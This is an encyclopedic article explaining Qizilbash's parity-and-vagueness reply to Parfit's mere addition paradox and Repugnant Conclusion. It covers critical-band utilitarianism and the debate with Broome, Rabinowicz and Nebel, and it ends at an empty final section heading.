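# Qizilbash's parity and vagueness response to the Repugnant Conclusion

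## The mere addition paradox and Parfit's way out

Population ethics is the branch of moral philosophy that compares possible worlds containing different numbers of people at different levels of well-being. One of its central puzzles, the mere addition paradox, comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. It starts from a few comparisons between imaginary worlds that each look right on their own but together seem to lead to a contradiction. In *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness* (2007), the economist Mozaffar Qizilbash developed a reply from a suggestion of Parfit's own. According to Qizilbash, adding people whose lives are worth living, but not good enough to improve the world, yields a world that is "on a par" with the original, meaning that it is neither better, nor worse, nor exactly as good.

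In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes what he calls the Repugnant Conclusion. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living. This follows quickly from the total view, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest total of whatever makes life worth living, because enough tiny amounts add up to more than any large amount. Parfit compares this to the way the greatest mass of milk might be in a heap of bottles that each hold a single drop. Someone who dislikes the conclusion can drop the total view. The mere addition paradox is more troubling because it leads to the same conclusion from judgements that many opponents of the total view share.

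### Three worlds

In *On Parity and the Intuition of Neutrality*, Qizilbash sets out the paradox with three small worlds, using a notation from the philosopher John Broome. Each world is written as a list, and each place in the list stands for the same person in every world. A number gives that person's lifetime well-being, and Ω means that the person never exists.

| World | Well-being of each person | Total | Average |
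|---|---|---|---|
| a | (10, 10, Ω, Ω) | 20 | 10 |
| a+ | (10, 10, 1, 1) | 22 | 5.5 |
| b | (8, 8, 8, 8) | 32 | 8 |

The scale is cardinal, so the size of a difference in well-being is meaningful as well as its direction. It also allows comparisons between people. Any positive number represents a good life, so the two people at level 1 have lives worth living.

The first two people are equally well off in worlds a and a+, but a+ contains two more people. Parfit calls this change a mere addition, meaning that the extra people have lives worth living and affect nobody else, and that their existence involves no social injustice. (Qizilbash leaves out the last condition for simplicity.) As an example, Parfit compares the world before anyone had crossed the Atlantic with a world in which the Americas are empty. It seems that a+ is not worse than a, since anyone who thinks it worse must say that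 it would have been better if the extra people had never lived.

Parfit thinks that neither the fall in average well-being from 10 to 5.5 nor the new inequality makes a+ worse. If lowering the average in this way were bad, whether a couple should have a child would depend partly on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, but research in Egyptology cannot bear on that decision. As for inequality, he agrees that it would be better if the extra people existed and were as well off as everyone else, but it does not follow that it would be better if they did not exist.

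Because a+ and b have the same population, they are easier to compare. In the move from a+ to b, the first two people lose 2 units each and the other two gain 7 each, so total well-being rises by 10 and everyone ends up equal. Principles of equality and beneficence both favour b. Anyone who denies that b is better would have to hold what Parfit calls the Elitist View, on which the fate of the best-off matters more than that of the worst-off, even when the worst-off stand to gain more than the best-off would lose. Few people find this view acceptable when they apply it to the actual world.

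The remaining judgement is that b is not better than a, and the support for it is less direct. Four people at level 8 is hardly a repugnant prospect, but repeating the steps that lead to b causes trouble. Suppose b were better than a because of the two steps just described, adding people and then levelling. The same steps apply to b. Adding four people at level 1 gives an average of 4.5. Putting everyone at 6 instead gives eight people at 6, which by the same reasoning is better than b. A third round can lead to sixteen people at 4, and a fourth to thirty-two people at 3. "Better than" is transitive, meaning that if x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z. The last world in the series would therefore be better than the first. If the series starts with ten billion excellent lives and continues long enough, it ends with an enormous population whose lives are barely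 worth living. A theory that avoids the Repugnant Conclusion has to deny that every world in the series is better than the one before it. Parfit, as Qizilbash reads him, does this at the first move by judging that b is not better than a.

### Where the contradiction comes from

One can consistently judge that a+ is not worse than a, that b is better than a+, and that b is not better than a. These judgements contradict each other only if "not worse than" implies "at least as good as".

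The basic relation is "at least as good as". One world is better than another if it is at least as good as the other and the other is not at least as good as it. Two worlds are exactly as good if each is at least as good as the other. Suppose the relation is complete, meaning that of any two worlds, at least one is at least as good as the other. If a+ were not at least as good as a, then a would be at least as good as a+ by completeness, and therefore better. But a+ is not worse than a, so a+ must be at least as good as a. It is then either better than a or exactly as good. If a+ is better than a, then b is better than a by transitivity, because b is better than a+. If a+ is exactly as good as a, then b is again better than a, because whatever is better than one of two exactly equal things is better than the other. Both cases contradict the judgement that b is not better than a.

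Nebel (2015), in *Incommensurability in Population Ethics*, gives a version of the paradox that moves from excellent lives to lives barely worth living in a single round. A contains one group of ten billion people at level 100. A+ adds so many groups of the same size at level 1 that the average drops below 2 (ninety-nine are enough). Z contains the same people as A+, all at level 2. If A+ is at least as good as A, and Z is better than A+, then Z is better than A. Nebel states the premise about addition in terms of "at least as good as" from the start. This is stronger than the claim that adding the extra people does no harm, and someone could accept the weaker claim while doubting the stronger one.

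### The possible exits

The most direct way out of the paradox is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion. Michael Huemer does so in *In Defence of Repugnance*, where he treats the conclusion as a theorem that Parfit proved but was unwilling to accept, and counts the intuition against it among the best candidates for revision.

One can also deny that mere addition is harmless. The average principle, which ranks outcomes by average well-being, makes a+ worse than a. It also has consequences that are harder to accept than the paradox. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, the principle ranks a world with one person in constant torment below a world with millions of people whose torment is only slightly less severe. Critical-level views do better on that case. They subtract a fixed positive amount from each person's well-being before summing, so with a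 critical level of 5, world a scores 10 and a+ scores 2. But this implies that the two people added in a+ make the world worse by existing, even though their lives are worth living and they harm nobody.

In 1987, Larry Temkin explored a more radical way out, which is to give up the transitivity of "better than". The judgements themselves give this idea some support, because inequality counts against a+ in a comparison with b, where the same four people share equally, but not in a comparison with a. If the relevant considerations change from one comparison to the next, the verdicts may not form a single ordering. But giving up transitivity may help less than it seems to. Several impossibility theorems in population ethics each prove that no ranking of populations can satisfy all of some set of plausible principles, and Arrhenius, in *Population Paradoxes without Transitivity*, shows how to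 prove them without assuming transitivity.

That leaves completeness. Qizilbash keeps transitivity and gives up completeness, as Parfit had suggested one might.

### Poets, novelists and rough comparability

Parfit asks what happens if the extra people in A+ have somewhat better lives. In Qizilbash's numbers, the improved world might be (10, 10, 2, 2), which is clearly better than a+. Parfit argues that someone who thinks a+ is not worse than a need not conclude that the improved world is better than a, since both may be merely not worse than a.

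He supports this with the example of a literary prize with three candidates, one novelist and two poets. A judge might think that neither the novelist nor the first poet is worse than the other. The judge might also think the second poet slightly better than the first, because poets can be compared more precisely with each other than with novelists. The judge need not conclude that the second poet is better than the novelist. Parfit describes all three as "in the same league".

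Parfit calls this rough comparability. Sometimes it reflects only ignorance, as when one candidate really is better but the judges cannot tell. Parfit thinks that in other cases the roughness is in the things being compared, and that even in principle there could be no precise answer to whether Proust or Keats was the greater writer. Poets and novelists can still be compared. Many poets would be worse candidates than the novelist, and Shakespeare was a much greater writer than P. G. Wodehouse.

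If a and a+ are only roughly comparable, it does not follow that b is better than a. World b is still better than a+, but transitivity also requires a+ to be better than a or exactly as good, and it is neither.

Parfit recognises that b still cannot be worse than a. If it were, then because a+ is worse than b, transitivity would make a+ worse than a, which it is not. This argument holds whether or not the ordering is complete. Parfit's own first statement of the paradox includes the belief that B is worse than A, and giving up completeness does not save that belief, only the weaker one that b is not better than a.

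Repeating the steps also fails to show that Z is not worse than A. By the same argument C is not worse than B, but "not worse than" is not transitive when comparability is rough. The first poet is not worse than the novelist, and the novelist is not worse than the second poet, yet the first poet is worse than the second. So C can be worse than A even though C is not worse than B and B is not worse than A.

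Parfit did not think this settled the matter. He described a second version in which the step that adds people also makes everyone already there better off. It is harder to claim that the result of this step is merely not worse, and Parfit himself judged it better. Someone who insists that it is merely not worse must still accept that the vast population with poor lives at the end of the series is not worse than the twenty billion excellent lives at the beginning.

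### French and Italian meals

Parfit's example of the poets is an instance of what the philosopher Ruth Chang later called the small-improvement argument. Qizilbash illustrates the argument with food. Let f be an excellent French meal, i an excellent Italian meal, and f+ a French meal slightly better than f. Suppose that neither f nor f+ is better or worse than i. If f and i were exactly equally good, f+ would be better than i, because it is better than f. But f+ is not better than i, so f and i are not exactly equally good. Since neither is better than the other either, they are incommensurate in Broome's sense.

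The argument depends on the claim that f+ is not better than i. If the two cuisines were exactly equal, the smallest improvement to one would make it better, but a slightly better sauce does not change how they compare. Philosophers and economists knew of this pattern well before the 1980s, at least for preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later gave the example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist, whose choice is not settled by a slight improvement in the legal career.

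The argument leaves open whether f and i are comparable at all. Many philosophers and economists have held that two things are comparable only if one is better or the two are equally good. On that view, the meals are incomparable. Chang begins *The Possibility of Parity* with cases where incomparability is hard to believe, such as whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative, or the choice between an afternoon at the museum and a hike in the woods. She claims that such pairs can stand in a fourth positive relation, which she calls parity, alongside better, worse and equally good.

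Part of the case for parity is the chaining argument. It uses a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. Chang holds that one such small difference cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. In *Heaps and Chains*, Elson (2014) asks whether this is a sorites, the type of argument that takes grains from a heap one at a time and concludes that a single grain is still a heap. If it is, the small steps prove much less than they seem to.

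In *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, Chang also describes a people who recognise only "better" and "worse". When one of them meets two equally good fish, he declares them incomparable because he overlooks equality. Those who recognise only three relations may be overlooking a fourth in the same way, and Chang suspects that Parfit is among them. As she understands him, Parfit gives up the idea that units can measure every difference in value, but still assumes that comparable things must be better, worse or equal, with equality sometimes imprecise. Qizilbash takes the word "parity" from Chang but defines it his own way, for things that are incommensurate yet comparable. Comparability matters to him because people sometimes dismiss Parfit's solution as a retreat into incomparability, as he observes in *The mere addition paradox, parity and critical-level utilitarianism*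 (2005).

A rival explanation of all these cases is that "better" is vague, as "bald" is, so no fourth relation is needed. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know how many hairs they have. Likewise, it may be indeterminate whether f is better than i, worse, or exactly as good, and it may remain so after one of them is slightly improved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists Broome among those who hold this view. If f and i are incommensurate, it is false that f is at least as good as i, whereas if the case is one of vagueness, that claim is neither true nor false. In later work, Parfit denied that the imprecision he had in mind was vagueness, while Qizilbash allows that vagueness might explain the meals example.

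The choice between vagueness and incommensurateness matters for the paradox. Suppose that only vagueness is involved, and that every way of making "better" precise would give a complete and transitive ordering. The derivation then goes through on each ordering, so none of them can combine the judgements that a+ is not worse than a, that b is better than a+, and that b is not better than a. Someone who relies on vagueness alone therefore has to concede that at least one of these judgements is not determinately true, whereas someone who holds that a and a+ are incommensurate can keep all three.

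## Adding one person: Qizilbash's parity view

Qizilbash wants to say how a and a+ compare, whereas calling them incommensurate only rules out ways they might compare. His answer is easiest to follow with a single extra person. Suppose we compare a world of two people at level 10, written (10, 10, Ω), with worlds that also contain a third person at some level µ, written (10, 10, µ). The first two people are equally well off in all these worlds, so any difference in value must come from the third life.

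According to Qizilbash, adding the third person makes the world worse if that person's life is miserable. This fits the view of the philosopher Jan Narveson, who argued in 1967 that we have a duty not to have a child if we can predict that it would be miserable. If µ is higher, so that the life is merely satisfactory, the world with the third person is on a par with the world without. If µ is higher still and the person flourishes, the addition makes the world better. Here Qizilbash departs from Narveson, who thought that utilitarians favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. Qizilbash based these stages on a tentative remark by the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson, who described lives at the top of the neutral range as "short of flourishing" and those at the bottom as "barely satisfactory".

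Rabinowicz (2009), in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, explains why merely satisfactory additions cannot all leave the world exactly as good as before. His reasoning is like that of the small-improvement argument. Since (10, 10, 2) is better than (10, 10, 1), they cannot both be exactly as good as (10, 10, Ω), so equality can hold at most at one level of the neutral range.

Both borders of the range are vague. A flourishing life is significantly better than a merely satisfactory one, and a miserable life is significantly worse, but there is no exact point at which a difference becomes significant. Qizilbash connects the lower border with borderline cases of a life worth living, and the upper border with borderline cases of what Parfit calls the valueless level, below which a life can be good for the person who lives it without making the outcome better. Rabinowicz is less sure that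 the lower border is vague. It may be sharp if the range begins exactly where a life is as good for a person as non-existence, although he grants that this point may itself be vague.

### Parity as rough equality

The formal account comes from Qizilbash's 2005 paper and starts from two undefined relations, "at least as good as" and "comparable with". He assumes that "at least as good as" is transitive and that everything is at least as good as itself, but not that it is complete. He defines "better than" and "exactly as good as" from it in the usual way. Two worlds are on a par if they are comparable but neither is at least as good as the other. As he points out in *The Parity View and Intuitions of Neutrality* (2007), parity is therefore a form of incommensurateness in Broome's sense, which exposes it to Broome's doubts about incommensurateness in general.

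"Better than" remains transitive on these definitions. Suppose x is better than y and y is better than z. Then x is at least as good as z. If z were also at least as good as x, z would be at least as good as y, because x is at least as good as y. But y is better than z, so z is not at least as good as x, and x is therefore better than z. The proof does not require completeness. Parity, like "not worse than", is not transitive. For example, (10, 10, 1) and (10, 10, 2) are both on a par with (10, 10, Ω), but not with each other.

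In a later chapter on the Repugnant Conclusion, Qizilbash also defines a looser sense of "at least as good as", in which x is at least as good as y if the two are comparable and x is not worse. This helps to show where the mere addition paradox goes wrong. World a+ is at least as good as a in the looser sense, since the two are on a par, but concluding that b is better than a requires the stricter sense.

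Because "comparable with" is undefined, someone could accept every definition so far and still insist that a and a+ are incomparable. Qizilbash settles the matter with what he calls the mark of parity. If two things are on a par, a slight change in one may leave neither better, but any significant improvement in one makes it better than the other, and any significant worsening makes it worse. If two things are incomparable, at least some significant changes leave neither better. For example, if the French and Italian meals are on a par, a slightly better sauce may not make the French meal better than the Italian one, but a significant improvement would. Similarly, a small rise in the third person's well-being may leave the two worlds on a par, while a rise from merely satisfactory to flourishing makes the world with that person better.

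The mark depends on a claim in addition to the definitions, namely that parity is a form of equality, though not precise equality. Qizilbash credits this claim to *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness*, among other papers. If two things are roughly equal in value, a large enough change in either should make one better than the other.

This is where he and Chang differ. Chang argues that even what Parfit calls imprecise equality is not a form of equality and that we should understand it as parity. Qizilbash holds that parity is rough equality, understood as a relation of its own. He takes this idea from the philosopher James Griffin, who wrote that we treat roughly equal things as equals when we choose between them, though with an uneasiness we don't feel when they are strictly equal. On this view, a couple can be indifferent about whether to have a child whose life would be merely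 satisfactory. Chang once took Griffin's rough equality to be much the same as her parity, but she now suspects that he meant some kind of indeterminacy.

Chang also uses the word "incommensurable" differently from Broome. She calls two things incommensurable if no common unit can measure their value, even if one is much better than the other. For example, achieving a lifetime goal does more for a life than a gourmet meal does, but no unit of well-being can measure how many times more.

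Whether parity is a form of equality matters for the mark, because if things on a par need not be close in value, a significant improvement in one may not make it better than the other. The philosopher Chrisoula Andreou holds that options can be on a par even when a moderate or large improvement in one does not settle which is better. Martijn Boot counts such cases as incomparability. Rabinowicz, who defines two things as on a par when it is permissible to prefer either one, does not use the mark.

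### The critical band

Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson had already developed Parfit's suggestion into a formal theory, critical-band utilitarianism. It uses the same sum as critical-level views. With a critical level c, the value of a world x is

V_c(x) = Σ (w_i(x) − c),

where w_i(x) is the well-being of person i in x and the sum runs over everyone who exists in x. But instead of choosing one critical level, the theory uses a whole band of them. World x is at least as good as world y only if V_c(x) is at least as great as V_c(y) for every c in the band. If some levels favour x and others favour y, the theory does not rank the two worlds.

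World a has two people at level 10, so subtracting c for each gives a sum of 20 − 2c. The sum for a+ is 22 − 4c. Subtracting a's sum from a+'s gives 2 − 2c, which changes sign at c = 1.

| Critical level c | Value of a | Value of a+ | a+ minus a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 10 | −4 |
| 5 | 10 | 2 | −8 |

A band from 0 to 5 contains levels on both sides of 1, so it leaves a and a+ unranked. If every level in the band were below 1, a+ would be better than a, and if every level were above 1, a+ would be worse. Worlds a+ and b contain the same four people, so the critical level cancels out and b is ahead by 10.

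The formula also reproduces the three stages of adding one person. Adding a third person at level µ changes the sum by µ − c, however well off the others are. If µ is below the whole band, the change is negative for every c and the addition makes the world worse; if µ is above the whole band, the change is positive for every c and the addition makes the world better. If µ is inside the band, the change is positive for some critical levels and negative for others.

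Qizilbash makes two changes to this theory. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson say only that worlds such as a and a+ are "not ranked", which would also be true if they were completely incomparable. Qizilbash says they are comparable and on a par.

He also makes the ends of the band vague. If the band runs from exactly 0 to exactly 5, adding someone at level 4.99 leaves the worlds unranked, but adding someone at 5.01 makes the world better. It is hard to believe that such a tiny difference separates a merely satisfactory life from a flourishing one. In 2005, Qizilbash argued that the mark of parity suggests inexact boundaries, and that an account based on parity needs vagueness to be plausible. In his 2007 article, he likewise treats the parity view as compatible with critical-band utilitarianism only if that theory allows for vagueness.

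Suppose that the neutral range ends at about 5 but that it is indeterminate whether it begins at 0.5 or 1.5. If it begins at 0.5, a+ is on a par with a, but if it begins at 1.5, a+ is worse than a. It is then indeterminate whether a+ is worse than a or on a par with it. So the reply to the paradox works for a+ only if a life at level 1 is clearly within the neutral range.

A neutral range of this kind, whether vague or exact, makes the relation "at least as good as" incomplete, and some philosophers think this relation must be complete. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) presents a proof that a few principles about dominance, personal good and small improvements together rule out a life whose addition always produces an unranked pair of outcomes.

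### How wide is the neutral range?

In a 2007 reply to Qizilbash, Broome objects that the mark of parity makes the neutral range too narrow. He argues that we intuitively think adding a person is very often neutral, so the range should be wide enough to contain two levels of well-being, one much better than the other. He says that on Qizilbash's view the range is "insignificantly wide".

Suppose, for example, that levels 1 and 4 are both in the neutral range and that a life at 4 is significantly better than a life at 1. Because level 1 is in the range, (10, 10, 1) is on a par with (10, 10, Ω). In the 2005 paper and the 2007 article, Qizilbash assumes that any significant increase in the added person's well-being makes the world significantly better, so (10, 10, 4) is significantly better than (10, 10, 1). By the mark of parity, a significant improvement in one of two worlds on a par makes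 it better than the other, so (10, 10, 4) is better than (10, 10, Ω). But because level 4 is also in the neutral range, (10, 10, 4) is not better than (10, 10, Ω), so the assumptions contradict each other.

So no two levels in the neutral range can differ significantly. If a difference of 3 units is significant, adding a life 3 units above the lowest merely satisfactory life makes the world better. This makes it hard to maintain that having a child is very often neutral.

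Qizilbash accepted this derivation in 2018 but offered several ways to soften or avoid its conclusion. One is to define "significant" by the effect on the world, so that an increase in the added person's well-being counts as significant only if it makes the world significantly better. The range is then narrow only in a technical sense. It could still include a wide variety of lives, from those that are barely worth living up to those at the valueless level, and a life at the top could be significantly better, in the ordinary sense, than one at the bottom.

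This reply needs an independent standard for when a world is significantly better. If a significant improvement is just one large enough to end parity, the mark holds however wide the range is, so it cannot show that the worlds are roughly equal in value. In a later chapter, Qizilbash raises a similar problem for accounts on which things on a par belong to the same "neighbourhood" of value. One could count a change as significant only if it moves something into another neighbourhood. But Qizilbash concedes that if the neighbourhoods are very large, it is less intuitive to think of parity as rough equality.

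Another way out is to drop the assumption that a significant gain for the added person is always a significant gain for the world. Perhaps adding one person makes the world significantly better only if that person's life is superlative, not merely flourishing. This move isn't arbitrary, since Rabinowicz also distinguishes what is good for a person from what contributes to the value of the world. If the two can differ in this way, the step from 1 to 4 may be significant for the third person but not for the world, and both levels can be neutral.

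Qizilbash is reluctant to apply the same reasoning at the bottom of the range. Doing so would mean that adding a life makes the world worse only if that life is utterly miserable, so adding someone who is merely miserable could be neutral. That conflicts with Narveson's claim that we have a duty not to have a miserable child. A miserable life may also not be worth living, in which case adding it is not a mere addition. He therefore suggests extending only the top of the range. The drawback is that this gives up the original view's claim that adding a person who flourishes, but not superlatively, makes the world better.

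He also considers weakening the mark, an idea he credits to an anonymous referee. The weaker version still allows that a slight change to one of two things on a par may not make it better or worse than the other. It requires only that either some significant improvement in one makes it better or some significant worsening makes it worse. Adding a miserable person can then make the world worse even if adding a flourishing person does not make it better. The neutral range can be wide and need not have an upper limit.

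Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson also allow the top of their band to approach infinity. If the band has no upper end, even adding someone at level 100 leaves the two worlds unranked, because critical levels above 100 still make the addition worse. This is much closer to Narveson's neutrality about making happy people.

Qizilbash acknowledges that this is no longer a rough equality view. Suppose that the range has no upper limit, and compare (10, 10, Ω) with (10, 10, 1). Raising the third person from 1 to 100 is surely a significant improvement, but it does not make the second world better than the first. The two worlds are therefore incomparable by the original mark, but on a par by the weaker one, because making the third person miserable would make the second world worse than the first. Under the weaker mark, things would count as incomparable only if no change in value could rank them.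 A critic who already sees Parfit's solution as a retreat into incomparability could reasonably object that the weaker mark just applies the word "parity" to the same cases.

Giving up the assumption about the added person's gain seems the more promising reply. It keeps the original mark and still allows a range that is wide in Broome's sense. But it needs an explanation of why, when nobody else is affected, a change from a merely satisfactory life to a flourishing one should make so little difference to the value of the world.

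## Broome's objections and Rabinowicz's alternative

Broome's objection about width assumes that there is a neutral range, but he had already argued in *Weighing Lives* (2004) that there is none. He calls the belief in such a range the intuition of neutrality. He finds it strongly attractive, but he concludes that keeping it would require giving up too much and replaces it with another theory.

### A single vague level

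Broome's theory has only one neutral level, ν (nu), at which adding a person leaves the world exactly as good as before. To get a world's value, we subtract ν from each person's well-being and add up the results, as on a critical-level view. Broome adds that it is vague which level ν is, so "better" has many sharpenings (admissible ways of making it precise), one for each candidate for ν. A comparison is determinately true if it holds on every sharpening, and indeterminate if it holds on some and fails on others.

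Rabinowicz compares this theory with its rivals using four small worlds. Adam and Eve exist in all four, but Cain exists only in B and C.

| World | (Adam, Eve, Cain) | Value | If ν = 1 | If ν = 2 | If ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4, Ω) | 7 − 2ν | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| B | (3, 4, 1) | 8 − 3ν | 5 | 2 | −1 |
| C | (3, 3, 3) | 9 − 3ν | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| D | (3, 3, Ω) | 6 − 2ν | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Suppose ν could be anything from 0 to 5. B is better than A if ν is below 1 and worse if ν is above 1, so it is indeterminate which world is better. C is better than B whatever ν is, because the same three people exist in both, and A is better than D for the same reason. The arithmetic is the same as in critical-band utilitarianism, but that theory leaves A and B unranked, whereas Broome holds that one of them is at least as good as the other, though it is indeterminate which.

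Vagueness also helps Broome with the question of where to set the level, ν. As Bykvist (2007) explains, if ν is the level of a fairly good life, a population of miserable lives can be better than a much larger population of good ones, while a much lower ν makes the Repugnant Conclusion more troublesome. Broome responds that ν has no precise value.

### Is parity a fudge?

Broome thinks that we most naturally understand neutrality as equality of value. Because equality can hold at only one level, defenders of a neutral range have to turn to incommensurateness, and he says that this "looks like a fudge" unless they can explain why adding people should produce it. The usual examples of incommensurateness come with an explanation. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between looking after his mother and leaving to fight. Love gave him a reason to stay and patriotism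 a reason to go, and nobody can say exactly how much each weighs. There seems to be no such conflict of values when Cain joins Adam and Eve. Whatever value there is in people's existing, B has more of it than A. In one of his 2007 replies, Broome adds the example of two glasses of lemonade that we value only for the pleasure they give. If neither is better, it is natural to say that they are equally good.

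Qizilbash can reply that parity, as he understands it, is a form of equality. But his main answer is that a single value can come in different kinds. A French meal and an Italian meal may be on a par even if we value both only for pleasure, and Parfit's poets and novelist may be on a par even if we compare only their achievements. Similarly, comparing A with B is more complex than comparing B with C, because Cain exists in only one of A and B. Broome concedes that this is the beginning of an answer.

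Nebel doubts that anyone can complete it. He proposes that two things are on a par only if each is better than the other in some way, and adding Cain at level 1 does not seem to make the world worse in any way. Appealing to the new inequality would not cover every case, because critical-band utilitarianism also leaves (4, 4, Ω) and (4, 4, 4) unranked if 4 is in the band, and neither world contains inequality.

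Parfit objected to Nebel's condition on grounds close to Qizilbash's. He suggested that Einstein and Bach might be imprecisely equal in genius just because they were geniuses of such different kinds. Nebel accepts that this could happen but finds no such difference in kind in a mere addition. Perhaps worlds are good in different ways when they are good for different people. Then (4, Ω) and (Ω, 4) should be on a par. But (Ω, 5) seems better than (4, Ω), and if any improvement to (Ω, 4), however small, would make it better than (4, Ω), the two worlds are equally good. Or perhaps the roughness comes from the number of people, so that every extra life adds some. Then adding a slightly bad life should sometimes fail to make the world worse, and (−1, −1) might not be worse than (−1, Ω), but Nebel thinks it clearly is.

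Qizilbash leaves open whether (4, Ω) and (Ω, 4) are on a par, and says complexity need not always lead to roughness. This is consistent, but if the neutral range begins where lives start to be worth living, he still has to explain why the roughness covers modestly good lives and not mildly bad ones.

Rabinowicz looks for the explanation in our attitudes. On his analysis, one thing is better than another if we ought to prefer it, and two things are equally good if we ought to be indifferent between them. They are on a par if it is permissible to prefer either. Each level in the neutral range can serve as ν and so produce a complete ranking of worlds, and Rabinowicz holds that it is permissible to follow any of these rankings. He also permits more cautious preferences, which follow the rankings from some stretch of the range where they all agree and have gaps where they conflict. Someone who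 uses level 1 prefers C to A, and someone who uses level 3 prefers A to C. If both levels are in the range, both preferences are permissible, so A and C are on a par without any clash of values. On this analysis, Broome's theory permits only one ranking, though it is indeterminate which, and Rabinowicz finds that dogmatic.

Nebel replies that matching preferences to levels is merely formal, because it does not explain why it is permissible to use different levels. If there are reasons on both sides, there must be some reason to prefer the world without Cain, and Nebel sees none. Broome rejects the permission itself. In *Reply to Rabinowicz* (2009), which Qizilbash quotes, he says that opposite preferences are permissible in matters of taste but that this is implausible in moral matters. Qizilbash suggests on Rabinowicz's behalf that public morality may require certain preferences in other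 cases and none in cases of mere addition, but this restates the intuition of neutrality and does little to explain it.

Rabinowicz suggests, perhaps more promisingly, that the neutral range might contain only lives that are neither better nor worse for a person than non-existence. Nebel can see how such a range might arise, since there may be no exact amount of happiness that makes up for a given amount of suffering. But lives in such a range are not worth living, and adding anyone whose life is worth living always makes the world better. World a+ would therefore be better than a, and Parfit's way out of the mere addition paradox would no longer work.

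### Vague borders

Broome also argues that a range with vague borders cannot contain any determinate cases of parity. Suppose that level 3 is determinately in the neutral range, but that it is indeterminate whether level 5 is in the range or above it. Adding Cain to A at level 5 gives (3, 4, 5), and it is indeterminate whether this makes the world better. But it determinately does not make the world worse. The same people exist in (3, 4, 5) and (3, 4, 3), and Cain is better off in (3, 4, 5), so (3, 4, 5) is better on every sharpening. If A were better than (3, 4, 5) on some sharpening, then by transitivity it would also be better than (3, 4, 3) on that sharpening, and level 3 would not be determinately in the range.

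Broome's collapsing principle, which applies to any comparative, such as "better" or "redder", rules out this combination. Under the principle, x is more F than y if it is determinately false that y is more F than x but not determinately false that x is more F than y. If x is (3, 4, 5) and y is A, the principle implies that (3, 4, 5) is better than A, which contradicts the assumption that level 5 is a borderline case. So if the upper border is vague, no level can be determinately inside the range. Broome's own theory avoids this problem because whenever it is indeterminate whether adding Cain makes the world better, it is also indeterminate whether adding him makes it worse.

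In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, Broome uses colours to explain the principle's appeal. Suppose a reddish orange is determinately not redder than a second colour, but it is borderline whether the second colour is redder than the orange. The second colour then has an advantage over the orange in redness, so it is puzzling that it is not simply redder.

Several philosophers have found counterexamples. Erik Carlson imagines two philosophers who are equally good in every respect except that one has greater rhetorical skill. It is indeterminate whether rhetorical skill matters to being a good philosopher, but if it does, more of it is better. So the less eloquent philosopher is determinately not better, but it is indeterminate whether the more eloquent one is. Rabinowicz points out that Cain's case has the same structure. A and (3, 4, 5) differ in only one feature, which determinately does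 not count against (3, 4, 5) and may or may not count in its favour.

Nebel's example is a flat table next to a pavement that is a borderline case of flatness. The pavement is not flatter than the table, because nothing is flatter than something flat. But we cannot deny that the table is flatter, because the pavement may not be flat. The collapsing principle then implies that the table is flatter, which means that the pavement is not flat after all.

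Luke Elson has since persuaded Broome that the principle has exceptions. Elson's example is a traveller who prefers large countries to all others and otherwise does not care about size. Ireland is not large, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is determinately no better than France as a destination, so the principle implies that France is better than Ireland. But that could be true only if France were determinately large. Broome considers the example sound but highly contrived. He thinks the principle may still hold in common cases, and he counts the principle as some evidence against incommensurateness, though no longer as a proof.

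A narrower principle might avoid the counterexamples, where the vagueness is about whether rhetoric matters at all, or how much unevenness the word "flat" allows, and has little to do with comparing things. Constantinescu, who defends Broome against Carlson, restricts the principle to cases where it is indeterminate how to rank the contributions of different dimensions. Nebel hesitates to reject this version, because the only counterexamples he can think of are cases of parity. The narrower principle does not threaten critical-band utilitarianism, where the vagueness about level 5 concerns where the band ends, not how to weigh one dimension against another. But it could be a problem for anyone who answers the fudge objection by finding competing dimensions in mere addition. The border might then be vague because the weights of those dimensions are vague, in which case the principle would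 apply.

Nebel also argues that the fudge objection applies to Broome's own view. He thinks that when "better" is vague, it is because things can be better in some ways and worse in others, and that nothing of this kind makes ν vague. Broome thinks the vagueness needs no explanation, since almost every predicate is vague. Qizilbash had already argued in *The mere addition paradox, parity and vagueness* that worries like Broome's also arise for the vagueness view.

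In his later work, Broome relies more on what he calls gradation. If levels 1 and 3 are both in a neutral range, (3, 4, 1) and (3, 4, 3) have the same standing relative to A, although (3, 4, 3) is better than (3, 4, 1). If ν is instead vague, the world with Cain improves relative to A as his well-being rises, because it is better than A on more sharpenings.

Broome argues that this matters for choice. His example is Sartre's student, but the argument also applies to Cain. Suppose Adam and Eve could have Cain at level 3 and decide not to. Later they can have him only at level 1, and they do. They end up with (3, 4, 1) when they could have had (3, 4, 3). If both levels are in the neutral range, each choice was permissible. On the vagueness view, at least one was wrong, because on every sharpening either ν is below 3 and they should have had Cain at level 3, or ν is above 1 and they should not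 have had him at level 1.

Rabinowicz can say that no permissible ranking places A above (3, 4, 3) but below (3, 4, 1), so the couple cannot have followed a single permissible set of preferences. Broome answers that they may have changed their minds, which need not be irrational. So the argument counts against parity only if parents who change their minds have done something wrong, and it is less obvious that they have than Broome thinks it is that the student has.

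### Greedy neutrality

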